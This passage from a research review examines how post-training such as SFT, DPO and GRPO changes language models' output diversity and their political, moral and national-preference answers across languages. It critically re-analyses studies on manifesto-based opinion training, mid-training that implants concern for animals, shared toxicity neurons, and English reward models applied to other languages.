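The experiment by Fortier and colleagues shows that SFT reinforces existing preferences more easily than it creates new ones. They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, which is too strong because their model learned the sandwich metaphor after seeing it five to seven times. Real SFT datasets can repeat a pattern thousands of times, as WildChat does with neutral answers.

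In the final experiment, the researchers used only base models and changed the prompt. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to complete "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of OLMo 3's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3's compared time to a thief. Clichéd examples of other metaphors had a similar effect, but less conventional examples led to more varied answers.

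A few words of the prompt can therefore determine whether a base model gives varied or uniform answers. Recent pretraining data may already contain conversations with assistants, so this result does not fully separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Fortier and colleagues suggest that such data may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to converge.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reaches the opposite conclusion using factual questions. The base version of Qwen3 14B gave ten answers that all fell into a single group for 1% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the chat version. Liu attributes the difference to post-training, and in a separate series of models traces the change to DPO, not SFT. But the higher rate in the chat version doesn't rule out that the base model already had this tendency and the prompt didn't bring it out.

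How similar a model's answers appear also depends on the measure. Liu found that all of Tülu 3's answers fell into one group for only 0.5% of questions, whereas Fortier and colleagues found the model's answers very similar. Liu's main measure groups answers by shared wording, so it can count two answers as different when they express the same idea in different words. On one set of questions, grouping answers by meaning raised the share of questions with a single group from 40% to 79%.

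Other evidence suggests that the training data helps determine which stage of post-training loses diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two assistants built from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model. For one, SFT on answers from two other models removed 62% of the diversity in meaning, and DPO removed another 4%. For the other, SFT on data from more sources removed 38%, and DPO another 23%. Both assistants ended up with little more than a third of the base model's diversity. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%, although they were much worse at following instructions. These paths differed more than would be expected if base models had a fixed tendency to converge that any post-training would reveal.

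SFT does not always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can start out too varied or too uniform, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target in either case.

Ziaei's results don't directly conflict with those of Fortier and colleagues, because they concern different kinds of variation. Fortier and colleagues sampled many answers to the same prompt. Ziaei took one answer for each of many descriptions of people, so the spread ratio at temperature 0 shows how much the answers change with the description. A model could look uniform in the first kind of test but varied in the second if it gave the same answer every time to a description of a young Kenyan woman and a different one to a description of an old Kenyan man.

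Ziaei concludes that post-training erases variation, whereas Fortier and colleagues would expect SFT to bring out answers the base model already favoured. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the Llama 3.1 base model the same survey questions with an assistant-style opening. If its spread ratio fell to about 0.6 and the Western and non-Western countries separated, SFT would probably have selected a behaviour the model had already learned in pretraining. If the ratio stayed above 1, SFT would be the more likely cause of the change.

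The answer would also matter for gaps between languages. Base models may favour different answers in English and Arabic, just as Llama favours a river and OLMo a thief. If SFT brought out these preferences, answers within each language would become more uniform, but the gap between the languages could stay the same or even grow.

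## English political training tested in five languages

The studies of Llama, Mistral and Tülu asked opinion questions only in English, so they could not show whether answers in other languages changed too. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained two assistants on political statements in English, then questioned them in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The assistants' opinions shifted in all five languages, with few significant differences between languages.

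Weeber and colleagues call their starting models "unaligned", meaning only that the models had not yet been given a political leaning. All of them had already gone through ordinary post-training. The researchers left out base models because these did not follow the answer format. The study therefore tests what further English training does to a finished assistant, not what the first round of post-training did to gaps the base model may have had.

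### Shared opinions and separate ones that agree

Suppose an assistant supports a carbon tax with probability 0.70 in both English and German. It may have a single opinion that it expresses in either language, or it may have learned separate opinions from English and German text that happen to agree. Comparing the answers can't distinguish these cases, because the language gap is zero in both.

Training the model in English alone can separate them, since they predict different changes:

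| What the model has | Answers before training | Effect of training in English |
|---|---|---|
| One opinion shared by all languages | Same in every language | All languages move |
| Separate opinions that agree | Same in every language | Only English moves |
| Separate opinions that differ | Different | Only English moves |

Weeber and colleagues therefore ran two experiments. The first tested whether existing assistants gave different political answers in different languages. The second trained two of those assistants in English to see whether their answers in the other languages also changed.

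### Choosing models with stable answers

The first experiment began with 15 models and the same 239 statements from European voting guides that Ceron and colleagues used to test OLMo 3. Each statement exists in all five languages, as an original or a translation, and the models had to agree or disagree with it.

Small changes in wording can affect a model's answer to such a statement, so the researchers used six versions of each: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a statement of the opposite view. They put each version into six prompt templates, with the answer options in both orders. This gave 72 prompts per statement, and they sampled 30 answers to each, or 516,240 answers per model and language.

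They then applied six robustness tests. One checked whether the 30 answers clearly favoured one side. Others checked whether the model kept its stance when the paraphrase, template or order of options changed, and whether it switched sides when the statement was negated or reversed. Random answers pass some of these tests by luck, such as the option-order test, which they pass half the time.

Only six models passed at least half of the tests on average: Phi-3.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R 35B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dropping the other nine removed a lot of noise, but it may also have removed some differences between languages. Four of the nine are from the Occiglot project, and each handles English and one of the other four languages. A model built for English and German seems more likely to show distinct German opinions than a general assistant.

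### Few significant gaps

A statement's score is the number of answers in favour minus the number against, divided by the total. A model that agrees in 24 of 30 answers and disagrees in the other 6 scores 0.6. The researchers grouped the statements into eight policy issues, from restrictive migration policy (16 statements) to liberal economic policy (55), and set the signs so that negative scores are left-leaning and positive ones right-leaning.

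The models' overall political position did not differ significantly between English and any of the four other languages. The main exception among individual issues was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages. In separate tests of each model, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed significant gaps between languages, on environmental protection and the welfare state.

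Weeber and colleagues conclude that the assistants do not reflect the differences between European publics, whose average positions on a left–right scale vary considerably in a 2023 Pew survey. This is plausible, but Pew did not ask people about the 239 statements, so its results don't show how much the assistants' answers to them should differ between languages.

The statistical methods also make small gaps easy to miss. To test each model separately, the researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the whole set of scores in each language and ignores which German statement matches which English one. Suppose a model's scores on the 16 migration statements run evenly from −0.75 to 0.75 in English, and each is 0.15 higher in German. All 16 scores would move in the same direction by chance about 3 times in 100,000. But the Kruskal–Wallis test would give a p-value of about 0.4 for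 the two languages, because the scores vary much more among statements than between languages.

The overall result comes from a regression, which has a different weakness. It uses English and Mixtral 8x7B as its reference points and allows the effect of language to vary between models. With the usual coding, its figure for German is the difference between German and English in Mixtral, not an average over the six models. The paper treats these figures as general, although it also reports that the effect of language differed significantly in some of the other models. The results do show few significant gaps, but they don't establish that the gaps are close to zero.

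Other tests have found larger gaps between Western languages. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 units higher in French than in English on the economic axis of the Political Compass, an online political test. But a few items can more easily distort the results of a short questionnaire. In the same study, five items accounted for 57% of the total item-level differences between Spanish and English on that axis, and some of the most influential items differ in substance between the two versions. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), Lerner and Yvon also point out that an earlier study reporting a strong influence of language did not control for prompt wording. Weeber and colleagues have an advantage over these studies because they used many wordings.

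### From party manifestos to preference pairs

For the second experiment, the researchers took English text with clear political stances from the Manifesto corpus, a collection of party election programmes in which political scientists have labeled each sentence by topic. They used only manifestos originally written in English, from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand.

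Two annotators decided which of the corpus's labels count for or against each of the eight policy issues. A sentence labeled "market regulation", for example, counts against a liberal economic policy and is therefore left-leaning. The annotators agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) and settled disagreements by discussion.

The researchers then sampled 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences. They put each into one of the English templates from the first experiment, once with "agree" listed first and once with "disagree" first, which gave 20,000 examples. In the left-leaning dataset, the preferred answer was to agree with left-leaning sentences and disagree with right-leaning ones. The right-leaning dataset had the opposite preferences. In both, "agree" was the preferred answer half the time, so a model could not do well just by agreeing more often.

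The researchers trained Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset with DPO. They used LoRA, which saves computing time by training a small set of additional weights while leaving the model's own parameters fixed. The two answers in each pair differ only in stance, which is the kind of wide value gap that let DPO change stances so much in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

### What changed in the other languages

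On most policy issues, the models moved toward the side they had trained on in all five languages. Phi-3.5 had no significant gaps between languages afterward. Llama 3.1 had one, on the welfare state after right-leaning training, and a smaller, non-significant gap on financial policy. If the models had kept separate opinions for each language, English training should not have changed their answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian.

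Weeber and colleagues also trained versions on data sorted by the Manifesto project's left–right scale instead of by the eight issues. These versions shifted in the expected directions, but less strongly, perhaps because many of the training sentences had little to do with the test questions.

The shift was much larger to the right than to the left, which the researchers attribute to the models' left-leaning starting point. The scale alone could produce such a difference. A model that gives the left-leaning answer 80% of the time scores −0.6. Pushing it 2 log-odds to the left would move the score to −0.93, a change of 0.33, while an equal push to the right would move it to 0.30, a change of 0.90. The result therefore does not show that models learn right-leaning opinions more readily.

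The English training did affect the languages unequally in one respect. After it, more answers failed to express clear agreement or disagreement, especially in French and Spanish:

| Language | Valid answers before | Valid answers after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% | −3.1 |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% | −5.8 |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% | −7.1 |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% | −10.8 |
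| French | 98.1% | 86.5% | −11.6 |

The paper's main text describes this change as minimal, which seems inconsistent with a loss of more than 10 points in two languages. The comparison is rough because the first column covers all six robust models, while the second covers only the trained versions of two of them. The researchers suggest that the models may have refused more often, given mixed answers or replied in English to prompts in other languages. If most of the missing French answers would have favored one side, the French scores could be off by more than 0.1, which is enough to hide a modest gap or create a false one.

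The test also closely resembled the training. The researchers trained the models to choose between agreeing and disagreeing in certain English templates, then tested them with the same templates and their counterparts in the other languages. To see whether the training had a wider effect, they asked the models to write short opinionated statements on four issues, with prompts such as "privatization" or "prioritizing privatization over public ownership". Llama 3.1 70B rated the stance of each statement.

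The left-trained models wrote the most left-leaning texts and the right-trained models the least, so the training affected more than multiple-choice answers. But almost all the models leaned left in their writing, even after right-leaning training. Training can thus shift a model's multiple-choice answers further than the opinions it expresses in longer text. The paper gives the writing instruction in English and combines the scores by model, so this experiment is stronger evidence that the effect carries over from multiple-choice answers to writing than that it carries over from English to Italian.

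### Shared opinions with room for differences

A shift in every language rules out fully separate opinions, but a model could still have a shared opinion with an adjustment for each language. Suppose its support for a policy has log-odds of 1.0 in English and 1.5 in Spanish, where the extra 0.5 comes from Spanish text. If English training lowers the shared part by 2, the values become −1.0 and −0.5, and the gap of 0.5 remains.

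*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of 14 languages. The prompt language shifted models' political positions somewhat but usually left the arrangement of ideologies intact. In such a model, English post-training would transfer uniformly to other languages.

The experiment by Weeber and colleagues can't distinguish uniform transfer from flattening, because neither of the models they trained had a significant gap between languages before training. A gap that starts near zero would stay near zero under either outcome. The experiment could have detected English moving away from the other languages, but it found little of that. Command R or Aya 23 would have been more informative choices, since both had significant gaps on some issues before the political training. If English training had moved those models equally in all languages, their gaps should have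 survived.

### Other languages, other models and earlier training

The five languages share an alphabet, belong to the same large family, and are all well represented in training data. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) suggests that changes made in one language may carry over more predictably to related languages, so the result may not hold for Arabic or Chinese. Assistants also show clearer differences between languages outside this group. For example, all 11 models in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. Weeber and colleagues chose Western languages partly because the statements in their study concern European politics and might make little sense elsewhere. They expect languages with little training data to behave much like English, but did not test this.

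The political training was also only in English, so the result could mean either that English has a special role inside the models or that training in any language would spread to the others. Training on German manifestos would help distinguish these explanations. If English has a special role, German training should change English answers less than English training changes German ones.

Some evidence from Chinese suggests that a model's values are shared more broadly across languages. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, compared a model's internal representations of choices that uphold official Chinese social values, such as patriotism and the rule of law, with those of choices that violate them. Adding the difference to the model's internal state as it answered increased support for these values in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish too. But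 this method doesn't train the model. The choices that violate the values also put personal or short-term gain first, so the effect may reflect a general preference for decent behaviour more than anything specifically Chinese.

Transfer may also depend on the pair of languages. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason about moral dilemmas in six languages, and report in *MET* that improvements spread according to linguistic rather than cultural similarity. They measured whether a model could correctly judge a dilemma from a described character's point of view, not what the model itself favoured.

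The effect of model size is also an open question, since the two trained models have only about 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models might share more between languages, or have enough capacity to keep more local differences.

The largest uncertainty about the effects of post-training is whether the assistants gave similar answers in five languages because their base models already did, or because post-training before the experiment had removed the gaps. The assistants' shared lean to the left doesn't show which, because studies differ on whether base models lean left too. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models from three families were close to neutral and their instruction-tuned versions were further left, though the base models' answers were poor and the estimates uncertain. But Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned left.

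If the earlier post-training worked like the manifesto training, it would have moved all five languages together and left any gaps between them unchanged, so their similarity would come from pretraining. But SFT on neutral answers like those in WildChat might have hidden the gaps instead.

Lerner and Yvon avoided the problem of questioning base models by measuring how well models predict different parties' texts. They ranked five party families by this measure in each of ten languages and averaged the results into scores from 0 to 4, where equal treatment would give every family a 2. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the manifesto experiment, social democratic parties scored 3.0 both before and after Meta's post-training, while nationalist parties scored 0.7 before and 0.8 after. Ordinary post-training hardly changed which parties' texts the model predicted best. However, a model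 can predict a party's texts well without agreeing with them, and an average over ten languages can stay the same while differences between languages shrink or grow.

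## English-only fine-tuning and values in other languages

The manifesto experiment showed that political training in English can shift answers in four other Western languages. A 2026 experiment with Llama 3.1 8B covered a wider range of languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, and tested a value that researchers had added to the model. Ordinary helpfulness training in English weakened this value in English and, on average, in the other languages. There is too little data on each language to show whether the value weakened equally in all of them.

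### Adding a value before fine-tuning

The starting model came from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that works to make AI systems more considerate of animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes the group's use of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model continues to learn by predicting text from documents chosen for a purpose. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to generate about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports, claiming that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. The documents covered many subjects but repeated phrases such as "sentient beings".

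In the later experiment, researchers fine-tuned the resulting model separately on 5,000 examples from each of two English datasets, Dolly (general requests with helpful answers) and Magicoder (programming problems with solutions).

They then gave the models two tests and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite grade the answers. ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment) measures consideration for animals. In one question, a farmer is thinking of culling the wild horses that have overrun the pastures. An answer can recommend culling and still get full marks if it discusses the ethical costs and less harmful options. MORU (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty) covers moral questions more broadly, such as how to stay patient with a grandmother who has dementia.

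| Model | ANIMA, English | MORU, English |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| After Dolly | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| After Magicoder | 65.2% | 71.9% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly lowered the ANIMA score by about 25 points (95% confidence interval 16 to 33). Fine-tuning on Magicoder raised it slightly, but the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.31). The researchers suggest that helpfulness training changes the parts of the model that also handle moral judgment, while training on code mostly changes other parts, but they did not check this by examining the model's internals. They also didn't test a third kind of data, such as mathematics, so it is unclear whether helpfulness data is unusually damaging or code is unusually harmless.

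Coding prompts did not preserve the value under reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained the starting model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The English ANIMA score fell to 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and 30.3% with coding prompts. The two runs used different reward models, so the prompts may not explain the difference between these scores.

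### Results in other languages

ANIMA has 30 questions in English and 84 in other languages. On the 84, Dolly lowered the average score by 15.7 points and Magicoder raised it by 9.9. In the same analysis, the English changes were −23.8 and +8.3. (The paper's abstract describes Magicoder's gain as 4.5 times larger outside English, but these figures make it about 1.2 times larger. The abstract's number seems to be left over from an earlier version that had miscounted the English questions.)

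The Dolly and Magicoder models therefore differed by about 26 points outside English, a gap very unlikely to result from the choice of questions. However, the scores for individual languages are based on only 3 to 10 questions each. The Dolly model scored 7.8% in Hebrew and 21.1% in Arabic, compared with 55.6% and 56.1% for the Magicoder model. If the difference between the models varies among questions as much as it does in English, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would extend about 20 points either way with ten questions and 68 points with three. The results therefore can't show that the difference was larger in Hebrew than in Arabic, or larger in either than in English.

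Even the smaller average loss outside English is hard to interpret, because the English and non-English questions differ. If the difference in loss is real, English training can create a gap between languages. For example, if English and another language both started at 60%, English would fall to about 36% and the other language to about 44%.

MORU has 67 questions in each of three languages. Averaged over all three, the models scored almost the same, 52.3% after Dolly and 51.2% after Magicoder. The researchers conclude that helpfulness training harmed general moral reasoning only in English. But in this test the English difference nearly disappeared too:

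| Language | Magicoder's lead over Dolly | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| English | +2.8 points | 0.23 |
| Hindi | −5.3 points | 0.11 |
| Malay | about −1 point (calculated from the average) | 0.83 |

Magicoder led by 25.5 points in the English-only test, which also had 67 questions. The paper does not explain why the lead shrank to 2.8 points. Unless the two English results can be reconciled, MORU is not good evidence that the effect is limited to English. The high p-values also don't show that the effect is absent in Hindi or Malay.

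Another problem with the Hindi result is that it reflects the models' choice of language as well as their moral reasoning. The Magicoder model answered Hindi questions in Hindi 60% of the time, and the Dolly model only 23% of the time. Answers in Hindi scored 22 to 27 points lower than answers in English, partly because they were worse and perhaps partly because the grader was biased. The 37-point difference in how often the models answered in Hindi would lower the Magicoder model's score by 8 to 10 points, which is more than its entire deficit.

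### Whether English training overwrote a shared value

The researchers argue that helpfulness training overwrote moral representations that all languages share. The ANIMA results support a weaker claim, that training in English damaged something the model uses in several languages. This could be concern for animals or the ability to write a careful answer.

Results on ANIMA's control questions suggest that the Dolly model learned to write worse answers, rather than to care less about animals. These questions check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that cannot suffer. A model that had only stopped caring about animals should have no trouble with them, yet the score on the English control questions fell from 56% to 22% after fine-tuning on Dolly. It rose to 78% after Magicoder. The researchers inspected 20 of the Dolly model's answers and found two partly incoherent. Dolly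 is known to contain errors and poorly written answers, and a model that learned to write worse answers in every language would lose points on ANIMA whatever its values.

"Overwrote" is also too strong because, as the researchers mention, the value may only have become less likely to show. One check would be whether a short reminder in the prompt, or a few training examples, restored the earlier scores in all languages.

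Some of the value may still have survived. On an older version of ANIMA, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.2% without any compassion documents and 17% to 20% after ordinary SFT. The Dolly model's 35.7% is well above that, although scores on the two versions of ANIMA are only roughly comparable.

### Implanted values and absorbed ones

Brazilek and Tidmarsh had already found that later training could weaken the implanted value. In one experiment, they trained one copy of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on compassion documents and another on questions and answers about animals. The document-trained model scored 76.8% on ANIMA, and the other scored 40.4%. After further training on 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%.

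It is not clear when such values survive. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues, who also trained models on documents about how AI systems behave, found that the effects persisted through SFT. They suggest that the order of training matters, because Tice and colleagues started from base models. But in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own experiment on a base model, SFT still greatly reduced compassion. Reinforcement learning did not, although the later experiment found a large loss with the same type of reward model. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training can outlast later training for helpfulness.

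A value absorbed in ordinary pretraining may be harder to remove because it can rest on millions of documents by different writers. The compassion documents were few, formulaic and among the last the model trained on before fine-tuning. They also tied compassion to an AI assistant's character, which SFT then reshapes.

The larger difference is that compassion was supposed to apply in every language. The starting model's ANIMA scores were about 60% in English and Vietnamese and 62% in Portuguese, so English training had little apparent language gap to preserve or erase. A more relevant experiment would implant opposite values in two languages, for example with Arabic documents that favour a policy and English ones that oppose it, and then fine-tune the model in English. Waight and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Chinese state news and found that the slant survived ordinary English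 post-training.

### Neurons shared between languages

English training can affect other languages because a model uses many of the same neurons for all of them. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) demonstrate this most clearly in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, then tested them in 17 languages. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

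The explanation lies in the layers where each neuron responds to a pattern and adds something to the model's internal state. For an internal state x, the output of such a layer is

Σⱼ σ(kⱼ · x) × vⱼ

where kⱼ is the pattern neuron j responds to, vⱼ is what it adds, and σ is a function that suppresses most negative values. If an English insult and its Spanish translation produce similar internal states, they activate the same neurons. Training that makes a neuron respond less to the English insult then does the same for the Spanish one.

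Li and colleagues found 36 neurons in mGPT, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic text. Some of them promoted words for the same subject, such as sex, in several languages at once. When they lowered the activity of all 36 neurons without any training, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO also made these neurons less active in every language.

The effect was strongest in Romance and Germanic languages and weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. It tended to be stronger in languages whose sentences the researchers could more accurately match to their English translations using only mGPT's internal states (a correlation of 0.73). English training thus had less effect on languages that the model represents less like English, which are also those it saw least in pretraining.

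Toxicity is easier to locate in a model than most values because it depends heavily on certain words. An opinion about divorce may have no comparable set of neurons. A model can also reason similarly across languages and still reach different verdicts. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Qwen 3.5 27B relied on largely the same ethical frameworks in each language, but its judgments varied more than its reasoning.

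Much of the sharing between languages seems to develop in pretraining, which can also leave small traces of one language in how a model represents another. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied how models make a verb agree with its subject, as in "she speaks". They tested each attention head, a component that moves information between words, by copying its output from a prompt with one subject into a prompt with another and measuring how much this restored the first subject's verb form. This showed which heads mattered in each language, and how much. The results for different languages became more similar during the pretraining of the model BLOOM.

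Instruction tuning then changed this similarity only slightly, and in both directions, across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. But the study compared languages within each model, so it would have missed any change to the maps that was the same in every language. It also covered only one grammatical task, and a model's answers about divorce can change even if its grammar circuits don't.

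### Reward models and preference data in 2024

Reward models can spread English preferences more directly, because developers can use one trained on English preferences to judge answers in Korean. This shapes the Korean answers even if no Korean speaker gave any feedback. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on 86,000 English preference pairs with ones trained on machine translations of those pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. In all four languages, the English reward models picked the better answer more often on average than those trained in the language itself. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base model, the English reward model scored 71.6% in Korean and the Korean one scored 67.3%.

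An exception to English's advantage was ordinary chat in Chinese, where the English version of the same reward model was 14 points less accurate than the Chinese one. Still, when Hong and colleagues used the English reward models to choose DPO training data, the resulting assistants beat those trained with target-language reward models in three languages and tied in Chinese.

These results concern the quality and safety of answers. The Korean reward model learned from English preferences translated into Korean, and the test was also translated from English. The experiment therefore shows that a preference can carry over from English to Korean, but not whether Koreans share it. If an English reward model carries American moral preferences, the same transfer could push Korean answers toward them.

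*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) examined preference optimization. It started from Aya 23 8B, which had gone through SFT in 23 languages, and compared DPO with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that, like PPO, learns from answers the model writes during training. Some runs used training data in all 23 languages, but the runs compared here used 50,000 prompts each, either all in English or divided among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo compared each new model's answers with those of the original. The table gives the new model's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

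| Method and training data | English | Languages not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | +18.5 | +2.0 |
| DPO, five languages | +22.0 | +3.8 |
| RLOO, English only | +9.0 | +7.3 |
| RLOO, five languages | +25.0 | +19.4 |

With English-only data, DPO helped English far more than other languages, while RLOO helped both almost equally. DPO has transferred better in other studies. It reduced toxicity in 17 languages in work by Li and colleagues, and it shifted opinions in five languages in the manifesto experiment. How much transfers seems to depend on what the model is learning as well as on the method.

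The test prompts excluded requests about particular cultures or places, so the study can't show any change in values. Much of the non-English preference data also paired an answer written directly in the language with one translated from English, and the reward model scored the direct answer higher about nine times in ten. Training on these pairs could make a model's Turkish more natural without changing the opinions it expresses.

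### How transfer varies by language

The most detailed recent evidence comes from reasoning tasks. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on puzzles whose answers a program can check. They trained each model separately in each of 11 languages and tested it in 14. The table compares the average gain from English training with the gain from training in the test language.

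| Test language | Gain from English training | Gain from training in that language | English gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 points | 26.4 points | 87% |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 85% |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 75% |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 74% |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 61% |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 54% |

Training in English improved results in every language, but least in Swahili and Telugu. Bengali gained almost as many points as German, so less training text does not always mean weaker transfer. In Lee and colleagues' moral-dilemma experiment, gains followed linguistic rather than cultural similarity. Korean and Hindi share a word order, and training in either one improved results in the other by 2.1 points, while training in Korean slightly worsened results in Chinese.

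Average gains also hid large losses. When Dobler and colleagues trained the chat versions of Qwen3 in Swahili or Telugu, the models became much worse at some tasks with English content, but not in the training language. Training in other languages did not have this effect. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of these losses may not recur, but the results are a reason to test each language separately for changes in values too.

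Dobler and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers and used no reward models trained on preferences, so their results are not a basis for predicting how far a moral or political view would spread between languages. A puzzle has the same correct answer in Swahili and English, so a model that improves in both has learned something that applies to both. There is no such correct answer to whether divorce is justifiable. English training could improve a model's reasoning in Swahili without changing the opinions it expresses in Swahili, or change those opinions without improving its reasoning.

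Their experiment does suggest another way English could influence answers in other languages. Some models received an extra reward for reasoning in English. After training in a single language, these models wrote about 90% of their reasoning in English, even when the question was in a language they had not trained on. A model that reasons in English about an Arabic question on divorce may draw on opinions it learned from English text and give a different answer than if it had reasoned in Arabic. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same moral questions in Arabic twice, having it reason once in English and once in Arabic.

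## National preferences in seven pairs of base and chat models

Most of the experiments so far either questioned models only in English or started from finished assistants. Bladon and Bent come closest to measuring language gaps before and after post-training, because they put the same questions to base models and their chat versions in English, French and Chinese. They tested only one kind of value, which side a model takes in a dispute between two countries. The gap between Chinese and English was wider after post-training in six of the seven pairs, but seven pairs is a small sample, and the base models' nearly neutral scores are hard to interpret.

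### Two countries and two opposite questions

Bladon and Bent used 79 short scenarios of 13 types, such as border skirmishes, espionage and trade coercion, with blanks for the names of two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the airspace of the second, which shoots it down and kills the crew. The first country blames a navigation error by the pilot, while the second says the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers filled the blanks with every pair from eight countries: China, the United States, France, Japan, Australia, Canada, Indonesia and Venezuela.

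Each model answered two questions about each scenario: which country acted more justifiably, and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China for the first question and the other country for the second. If it names China both times, it is probably reacting to something other than the question, such as the order of the names.

The model answers with A or B, and the score is the log-odds of the letter that stands for China, averaged over both orders of the countries. If China is option A and the model gives A a probability of 0.80, the log-odds are log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. If the model gives China a probability of 0.60 when the countries are swapped and China is option B, the log-odds are 0.41. Averaging the two gives a score of 0.90 and cancels out any general preference for the letter A. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

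The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which the two questions got opposite answers in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. The main findings were the same with a threshold of 50%, which kept 75 scenarios, and with one of 90%, which kept 18. But the filter doesn't show that the base models understood the questions, because half of the combinations involve chat models. If the chat models always reversed their answers, as they should, and the base models answered at random, about 75% of the combinations would still give opposite answers, which is enough to pass the 70% threshold.

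### From base to chat in English

The table shows each model's score for favouring China in English. The paper does not list the base scores of Mistral, Llama and Gemma separately, so those come from its other figures.

| Pair | Maker's country | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | about −0.3 | −1.01 |
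| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 |

Bladon and Bent describe every base model except GLM as near neutral. This is reasonable for Qwen, whose score is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.15), but it understates the preference of Yi, whose score corresponds to odds of 1.6 to 1 against China.

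Qwen changed most. Its chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. The odds rose about 21-fold from the base model. (The abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the final odds.)

In every family but Yi, six of the seven, the score moved in the direction of the maker's country or bloc. Western-made models moved against China, and the other Chinese-made models moved toward it. Six out of seven is not significant by a simple count (p = 0.125). A t-test that accounts for the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but p rises to about 0.08 without Mistral, whose scores are the least reliable.

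"Toward the maker" also overstates how much the chat models favoured their makers' countries. In English, Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on favouring France, its maker's country. The three Western-made chat models disfavoured China most when it was compared with Indonesia, Canada and Australia, and least when it was compared with the United States, so they don't seem to have favoured the United States in particular. The Chinese-made models also differed from one another. Qwen favoured China by 4.34 against the United States but by only 0.78 against Indonesia. Yi clearly favoured China only against the United States, and Baichuan only against Indonesia and Venezuela.

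### The gap between Chinese and English

The language gap is a model's score in Chinese minus its score in English, so a positive gap means the model favours China more when asked in Chinese. The last two columns show how far post-training moved the answers in each language. The Chinese column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Pair | Gap in base model | Gap in chat model | Shift in English | Shift in Chinese |
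|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | +0.60 | +2.64 | −2.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 | +0.06 | +0.69 | about −0.75 | about −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 | +0.13 | +0.61 | about −0.75 | about −0.3 |
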